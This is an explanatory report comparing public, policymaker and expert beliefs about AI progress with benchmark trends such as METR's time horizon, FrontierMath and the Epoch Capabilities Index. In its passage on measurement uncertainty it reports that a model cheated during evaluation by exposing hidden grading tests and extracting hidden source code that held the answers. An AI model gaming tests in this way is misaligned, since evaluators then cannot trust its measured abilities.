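# Why public, policymaker and expert beliefs about AI progress differ from measured trends

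## What is compared when beliefs about AI progress are set against measurements

Survey results about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often differ from test results. Surveys record what people believe AI systems can do, how fast they think the systems are improving, and what they expect next, while tests measure how the systems perform on set tasks.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys specialists, members of the US public and people with a record of accurate forecasting. An early question was about FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which the best AI system then scored 19%. The median expert expected the top score to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.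 By September 2026 the top score was 94%, according to Todd (2026), who had sat on the panel, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Both groups' forecasts were too low, and the public's were further off. But Epoch AI, the research group that developed FrontierMath, found that in a separate survey, the median forecast of the same score for the end of 2025 was almost exact.

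### The terms of measurement

FrontierMath is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models (the trained programs behind chatbots and similar products). The version in the LEAP question has 300 problems, which can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models are tested on FrontierMath, helped to fund it and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

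A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. About a quarter of these problems are near the level of a mathematical olympiad or a strong undergraduate course, half need serious graduate training, and a quarter need a specialist in the relevant branch. A model could therefore score 75% without solving any of the hardest quarter, but to score 94% it would have to solve about three quarters of those problems too.

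A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath is now saturated by the 90% threshold that Murphy and colleagues use. Scores on a saturated benchmark level off because there is little room left to improve, and readers who do not know this may think AI progress has stopped. Test designers then need a harder benchmark, which has become difficult to build. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a list of its findings in the field, advises that a new benchmark must give up at least one convenience of the old ones: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or human experts who outperform the models. Some measures do not use percentages, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete.

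A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not a company has released it. Including unreleased models matters for any comparison with public belief, because people can only try the models that companies have released.

### Whose beliefs

The comparison involves the public, policymakers and experts. The public means adults in general, whom pollsters reach through national samples. Policymakers are legislators, ministers, regulators and the staff who brief them. Each survey defines experts differently. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, counted as experts people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 and whose work related to AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on the field. LEAP uses a broader definition, covering computer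 scientists who research AI, economists, people who work at AI companies, and research staff at policy institutes. The policy institute staff study policy but do not make it, so their answers cannot stand in for legislators' beliefs.

Superforecasters often appear alongside the experts, but they qualify through a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of those on the LEAP panel earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament on world politics sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Such a record shows skill in weighing evidence and assigning probabilities, but not any particular knowledge of AI.

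The phrase "experts believe" can mislead even when it describes a single survey. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between their four expert categories but wide differences between individuals, so a person's profession is a poor guide to their forecast. The heads of the leading AI companies have publicly predicted much faster progress than the median panelist expects.

### Four things a survey can ask

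Some questions concern what AI can do now. LEAP, for instance, asked its panelists to name the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025. Anyone with access to a current frontier model can check such an answer by giving the model the task in question.

Other questions concern how fast AI is improving, for example whether the best models gained more this year than last. Answering them requires at least two measurements, made in the same way at different times. Someone who uses a chatbot daily may know well what it can do now but have no idea how fast it is improving, particularly if they never used the previous version.

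A forecast of what AI will do by a certain date needs a rule for deciding whether it has happened, and that rule can make the outcome depend on more than what AI can do. For example, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The question resolves to "yes" only after the institute credibly reports a solution. If humans did part of the work, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

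On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He had found it working with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The LEAP question can still stay open for years, because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Many panelists with low forecasts had cited that delay, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). A low forecast for 2027 could therefore reflect doubt about AI or familiarity with the prize rules.

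The remaining kind of question is about whether people welcome AI progress. Pew asks whether AI will have a positive effect on jobs, medical care or elections over the next twenty years. The polling company Ipsos asks whether products that use AI make people nervous or excited, and no benchmark can show that such feelings are mistaken.

"AI is moving too fast" belongs with these questions about what people welcome, although it sounds like a statement about speed. People agree with it when they believe AI is improving faster than they would accept. Their answer doesn't reveal how fast they believe AI is improving, so it can't show whether their belief matches the measured rate. A person who thinks AI is barely improving, and who would like it to stop, will agree that it is moving too fast. So will a researcher who follows every benchmark and wants more time for safety work. An engineer who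 knows the trend as well as the researcher does, but is impatient for new medicines, may well disagree.

Preferences can also affect answers to factual questions. Murphy and colleagues warn that respondents may use a forecasting question to express what they want. They propose tying payment to accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, sets the penalty as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and reports 20% faces an expected penalty of 0.16. Reporting 50%, perhaps to make a point, raises the expected penalty to 0.25. This method works only when the outcome will eventually be known, so most opinion polls cannot use it.

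### The perception gap

The perception gap is the difference between what a group believes about AI and what measurements show. The group may overestimate or underestimate AI's abilities, how fast they are improving, or their consequences. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Underestimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Thinking that no model can write a working program, when current ones can | Trusting a chatbot with legal references that it often gets wrong |
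| Rate | Expecting next year's models to resemble this year's while scores climb steeply | Concluding from one striking result that abilities double every month |
| Consequences | Expecting no change in an occupation that is already shrinking because of AI | Expecting mass unemployment within a year from tools that few firms have adopted |

Someone may overrate today's chatbots, whose answers sound confident, and also underrate how quickly they are improving. Beliefs about AI's consequences call for different measurements than beliefs about its current abilities or rate of improvement, since employment and productivity figures bear on them more directly than benchmark scores do.

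The measurement itself may be wrong. If *B* is the level of ability a group believes in, *M* the measured level and *T* the true one, then

*B* − *M* = (*B* − *T*) + (*T* − *M*).

The first bracket is the group's error and the second is the test's error. Suppose a benchmark overstates the models' abilities because its answers leaked into their training data. A member of the public who has never heard of the benchmark, and who believes the models are less capable than its scores indicate, could then be closer to the truth than a specialist who quotes it. A perception gap is therefore a reason to check both the belief and the measurement for mistakes.

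### From capability to policy

Seven steps connect what AI can do to what governments do about it: capability, measurement, visibility, personal experience and news, inference, stated belief, and political action.

Capability is what a model can do under given conditions, and it can go unnoticed when nobody has tried the right task or spent enough time and money on it. Measurement fails when the test conditions differ from those people have in mind. Announced breakthroughs may involve no test at all. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe such announcements as "a numerator without a denominator", since companies publicise successes but seldom the failures, the cost or the amount of human help. They gave five models the same 68 unsolved problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. The best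 model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% of them and the others solved none. That same year, AI helped to settle several famous open problems. People who saw only the announcements would overrate what a model can do alone on a small budget, while those who saw only the benchmark would underrate what a mathematician can get out of a model with more time and money.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a related limit as a measurement. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified within a day that it is correct. The certificate contains nothing about AI, so it does not show how much of the work Claude did.

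A result lacks visibility when few people can access it or read the form it is in. Companies never release some of the frontier models they train. Alpöge's proof is public, but it was published as 17 million lines of code with no conventional paper in English, so even most mathematicians rely on someone else's account of it.

Nearly everyone's picture of AI comes from personal experience and news, and each can mislead. People may use an old or free chatbot and may never ask it anything hard. News reports leave out details. In June 2026 the best model answered six or seven of ten research-level mathematics questions correctly, and *Scientific American* reported the result under the headline *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). The grade fits the score, but a reader who sees only the grade may think the model is mediocre at mathematics.

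Inference, the step from what people have seen to what they conclude, can fail even among people who have seen the same evidence. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported significant disagreement over what it would mean if AI systems became able to automate AI research. Some people expect progress to accelerate enough to transform the economy, and others doubt the effect would be nearly that large, so some of them must be wrong.

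A survey's reported results can differ from what respondents believe because of how the question was asked or how the answers were reported. LEAP asked panelists what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios. This was an error, because a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect three colleagues in ten to call it rapid, and the institute corrected it after an outside critic explained the problem. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about machines taking over tasks and about machines taking over occupations, and its *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that other writers have reported the answers about tasks far more widely. LEAP experts also forecast the share of US working hours that AI will assist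 in 2030, and the figure Stanford HAI gives for this is more than four times as high as the one in Murphy and colleagues' paper. This is probably a copying error, because the public's figure is the same in both.

The date of a law is weak evidence of what legislators believed about AI. A legislator may understand the trend in AI progress but do nothing because voters care more about other issues, the legislature is slow, or the pace seems welcome. Another may push a bill through early based on an exaggerated claim.

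## How AI progress is measured and what the trends show

Two measures are especially useful for judging how fast AI is improving because they cover several years. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take humans. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before, though the size of the speedup differs between them, and the time horizon has become less precise as models have become too capable for METR's tasks.

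### The time horizon, step by step

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a result that a program can score. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, because two is double one and half of four.

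These professionals start each task with little background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project would often finish a "two-hour task" in less than two hours.

METR then gives an AI model the same tasks, along with the tools it needs, and lets it attempt each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating. Each task now has a human completion time and a success rate for that model.

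Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential equals 1, and *p* is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

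The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting *p* to 0.8 requires the exponential to equal 1/0.8 − 1, which is one quarter. Taking logarithms gives

log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* = ln 4 / *b* ≈ 1.39 / *b*.

Because the logarithms are to base 2, a difference of 1 means a doubling, so the 80% horizon is ln 4 / *b* doublings below the 50% horizon.

Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a *b* of 0.7. Its 80% horizon is 1.39 / 0.7, or about two, doublings lower, which makes it one hour. The curve gives these chances of success:

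| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

Someone who needs near-certainty can delegate only much shorter tasks. The same formula puts this model's 99% horizon at about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

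If *b* is the same for every model, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is constant, so both double at the same pace. METR has found the two trends very similar.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, based on how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. AI models typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

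The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's first estimate of the trend, published in March 2025, was that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

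METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its measurements in January 2026, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Its estimate of the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models. But the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024.

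Part of that difference comes from AI progress and part from the tasks. The old tasks also gave shorter doubling times for recent models, at 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. This is evidence of a real acceleration because the tasks are the same in both periods. Changing the tasks shortened both figures by about a fifth. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty.

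METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

A doubling time of *D* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) a year:

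| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These differences compound. A horizon that starts at one hour reaches about 11 hours after two years if it doubles every seven months, and about 100 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months.

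The November doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that the fast pace continued. It is about 110 days, which lies between the two estimates that METR had already published in January, so the table doesn't support reading the drop from seven months to 3.6 as a further speed-up during 2026.

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without that assumption. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, while outside that range METR's assumption held fairly well. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

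The best models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. In version 1.1, GPT-4's horizon is about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is an hour. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore reflect the scale more than improvement in the models.

That can't explain later growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes, followed in November. The horizon doubled 2.4 times in those nine months, or once every 3.7 months, and all of that growth was above the easy stretch. This is only a rough check because it uses two models with wide error margins, but the result is close to METR's November figure.

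### Why the best models are the hardest to measure

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which is over a year of progress if horizons grow tenfold a year.

METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from the original tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, and refits the curve to get a new horizon. It does this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

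The intervals widen for strong models because METR has few tasks that they fail. This is another case of saturation, even though the measure has no maximum score. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Some random samples of the tasks leave out most of the five it never solved, so they contain little evidence of the model's limits and the fitted horizon is much higher. The lower end of the interval is more certain because METR has plenty of shorter tasks.

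Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By May 2026 even that set was too easy, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A work week is well over 16 hours, so METR could not have supported an estimate that long with the old tasks alone.

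Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that human times in the November set are again mostly estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's calculations to test how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats each task's length as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in the lengths widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

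The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The rate would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened because METR may have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, which METR's public data can't rule out. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does.

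The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single time horizon estimate. A doubling every three to four months is reasonably firm for METR's kind of task, but an estimate that a particular model has a 12-hour horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Cheating by models makes the measurements more uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In some tasks it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon is higher if such attempts count as successes than if they count as failures, and METR found that the result depended heavily on which attempts it detected and how it treated them. METR published this account under a confidentiality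 agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve it.

The idea of a horizon may stop being useful for very long tasks. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. But several people can build separate parts of a month-long project, and a project that takes years of work nearly always consists of smaller ones. If this were always true, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, and a longer horizon would add nothing.

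Cotra thinks it probably isn't quite true, because people on a large project benefit from a shared sense of the whole that no written plan fully captures. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that sense might take two months. But she thinks this approach might still work well for many software projects, because AI models are cheap enough to use for far more planning and documentation than people have the patience to do. She adds that it isn't yet clear how far this will go. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team, instead of one person working alone.

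### How the ECI puts benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark can't distinguish between models that are too weak for it, because they all score near 0%, just as it can't distinguish between models that have saturated it. Models improve so quickly that they spend little time between these two extremes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a statistical framework that combines many benchmarks, and the ECI grew out of this work.

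The framework assigns each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*. The expected score is

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Nobody knows *C*, *D* or *a* in advance. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the observed scores together.

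Scores from different benchmarks can be put on one scale if enough models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and almost nothing on a hard one, while the newest model scores almost 100% on the easy one and 80% on the hard one. Neither benchmark measures the gap between the two models well. But if a model released between them scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one, its scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the old and new models can be placed on the same scale.

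The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve as METR, but it estimates the difficulty of a benchmark from the models' own scores, whereas METR bases the difficulty of a task on how long people take to do it. The ECI therefore avoids the problem of timing people, but its points have no everyday meaning. A model with 160 points isn't twice as capable as one with 80, and no number of points corresponds to an hour of work.

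Small differences in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) mean little. Epoch AI gives o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, a score of 147, with a 90% interval from about 145 to 149. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a few weeks earlier, scores about 145, with an interval from 143 to 147. The intervals overlap, so the ranking of these models is uncertain. A rise of ten or twenty points over a few years is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

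### The speed-up since 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90%. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, beginning in October 2024.

Epoch AI uses "acceleration" to mean that the time horizon is doubling more often. It takes the logarithm of the horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and acceleration makes the line steeper. An acceleration of 40% means 40% more doublings a year. A horizon that keeps doubling every seven months is not accelerating in this sense, even though its exponential growth adds more minutes each year than the year before.

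The size of the ECI's acceleration depends on how fast models were improving before 2024. That earlier pace is less certain than the faster pace since 2024, which is estimated from better data. Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. If the earlier pace was 10 points a year instead of 8, the acceleration would be 50% instead of about 90%.

Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. AI companies were also making more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Epoch AI found that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without this kind of reasoning have gained 6 points a year. This fits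 the idea that reasoning models caused the speed-up, but the ECI's turning point comes five months before the first reasoning model's release.

The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of task. Epoch AI examined four measures, including the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and found an acceleration in three of them. The evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best on such verifiable tasks because a program can check each attempt and reward it accordingly. Two measures that both lean towards verifiable tasks can agree and still provide little evidence about AI's other abilities.

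### The latest scores and what they cost

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra's score is 12 points higher than the 154 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025, a gain equal to about ten months of progress at the pace since 2024.

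Lee also calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each kind go into the index. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places. Hong (2026) tried both on Epoch AI's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that neither met the group's standard for an employee.

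On several individual benchmarks there is almost nothing left to gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of the model, gives these results:

- 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems harder than the rest of FrontierMath
- 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out
- 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark

Scores on other benchmarks can still rise. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer through its ordinary screen and programs.

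The same benchmark shows how newer models can reach a given score in less time. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra scored higher in about 40 minutes. The time needed to reach Sol's score therefore fell by almost half, or more, within about five months. A faster model isn't necessarily cheaper, since it can use more expensive computing. But a chart that shows only the best score leaves out this kind of progress, which matters more to many users than a few extra points.

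### Famous problems in mathematics

AI has also solved problems that no person had solved. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) control how the prime numbers are distributed. The negative even numbers are zeros, and the hypothesis states that all the others are complex numbers with a real part of exactly one half. The proof tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the smooth formula that approximates it.

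GPT-6 Astra solved two Erdős problems without human guidance in Epoch AI's test. OpenAI reports that the model had helped solve other long-standing open problems by the time it was released.

METR's method can't measure such results, because nobody has completed an open problem and so it has no human completion time. The 167 years it took to settle the Riemann hypothesis can't be used instead, since thousands of mathematicians worked on it intermittently and most of their work led nowhere. Mathematicians and AI companies also choose which problems to attempt, and a famous one may be solved because someone finally spent enough on it. Solved problems are strong evidence of what AI can do at its best, but counting them gives a poor estimate of how fast it is improving.

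## Whether benchmark trends overstate progress in real work

A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. Much paid work has neither, so models may do worse at it than on benchmarks. People who judge AI by what it does for them at work could then be right to rate it lower than people who judge it by benchmark scores do.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference between benchmark results and real work. He used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor. The 80% time horizons he derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

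### How Naam got the two horizons

For the benchmark side, Naam converts newer models' ECI scores into METR time horizons, using how the two rise together in models that have both. He does this for models matched to the companies' data, and again for the best model in existence on September 1, 2026. He also uses the horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress written by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

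| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, matched models | 33 | 41 |
| ECI, best model on September 1 | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |

The converted horizon for September 1 was 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 and 177 gives workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are a fairer test of the benchmarks because they don't compare one company's everyday use with the best model anywhere.

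The workplace data come from real requests by staff. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's method. An AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at each task. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. Google's figures come from the model card, a technical summary, for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

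### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI published newer data on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Without help, agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Researchers also changed what they delegated, and agents are far better at some of this work than at the rest, which makes the rise harder to interpret. In January researchers used agents mostly to write code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also using them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

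Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work. If checks grew from 20% of the tasks to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents did not improve. The shares are invented, but the increase is nearly as large as the rise OpenAI reported.

A changing mix of tasks can also hide progress. People give agents harder work as the agents improve, but harder work doesn't always take a human longer. OpenAI found in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level work than before.

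If the mix is ignored, the rise from 23% to 46% fits METR's growth rate quite well. On METR's curve, the rise equals 1.5 doublings of the horizon with a *b* of 0.7, the value in the previous section's invented example, or 2.6 doublings with a *b* of 0.4. Over seven or eight months, that means a doubling roughly every three to five months, compared with METR's November estimate of 3.6 months.

Naam, by contrast, finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. But four months is a short period, and a change in the easier tasks that people delegate could move an 80% horizon considerably.

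The same company's data can also leave very different impressions. In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction and can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, so readers who remember "a few days" but forget the supervision will overestimate the agents. The 12-minute horizon alone can give the opposite impression, even though the agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

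### How much of the 33-fold gap is real

Naam answers three criticisms of his comparison: that the ECI is the wrong index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he uses, and that some of the workplace tasks were impossible.

The choice of index can't explain most of the gap. Recently, ECI has risen by about 15 points a year while the horizon has grown about tenfold. At that pace, a 33-fold error in the horizon would require an error of about 23 ECI points, but Epoch AI's intervals are only a few points wide.

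The conversion may still give horizons that are somewhat too long. In METR's own tests, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week. If that is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is a quarter as long, as in the invented example, then its 80% horizon is about 10 hours. Naam's figure for the best model as of September 1 is 26.7 hours.

A lead by Anthropic wouldn't affect the ratio of 33, which concerns models matched to OpenAI's data. But it could mean that OpenAI's slow growth at 80% isn't typical of the leading companies. METR had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible. Public scores don't suggest that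 Anthropic has a large lead, since Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind GPT-6 Astra on the ECI.

The criticism about impossible tasks is much stronger. An employee may ask an agent for something nobody could do with the information and access provided, or for an experiment based on an idea that doesn't work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. A classifier that sometimes marks a success as a failure has the same effect as an impossible task.

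A few such failures shorten the 80% horizon drastically. Take the invented model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a *b* of 0.7, and suppose that some share of its tasks fail whatever their length:

| Tasks that always fail | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 10% | 3.2 hours | 31 minutes |
| 15% | 2.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 2.4 hours | None |

In the last row, even the shortest tasks succeed less than 80% of the time. The model itself is the same in every row.

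OpenAI's data seem to show something like this. The 80% horizon is 12 minutes and the success rate on tasks of two to four hours is 46%, which together imply a 50% horizon of around two hours, ten times the 80% horizon. METR's 40 hours for Astra is about 20 times the two-hour estimate. That gap is still wide, but far narrower than the 133-fold gap for the best model at 80%.

A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain slow growth in time horizons, however, because it shortens every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The share would have to rise, perhaps because people become more ambitious as agents improve.

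Naam's comparison may also mix task times for different kinds of workers. METR's times come from contractors who are new to each project. When METR timed both contractors and its own engineers on issues from its own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster, as Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who already knows the project, METR's contractors might need one to three and a half hours for a "12-minute" task. Correcting for this would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. This is a rough calculation, since METR's comparison covered only a few issues and OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of person its estimates refer to.

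Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how much work people can hand over without checking it. His evidence for the exact size of the gap is weaker, and his evidence that progress is slow is weaker still. Gaps this large between kinds of work aren't unusual. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. Even if the true factor is 33, that is only about five doublings, so workplace horizons would reach today's benchmark horizons in about 18 months if they grew at the current pace of METR's benchmark trend.

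### Work that depends on judgement

OpenAI's researchers mostly delegate work whose results somebody can check. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that no program can score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

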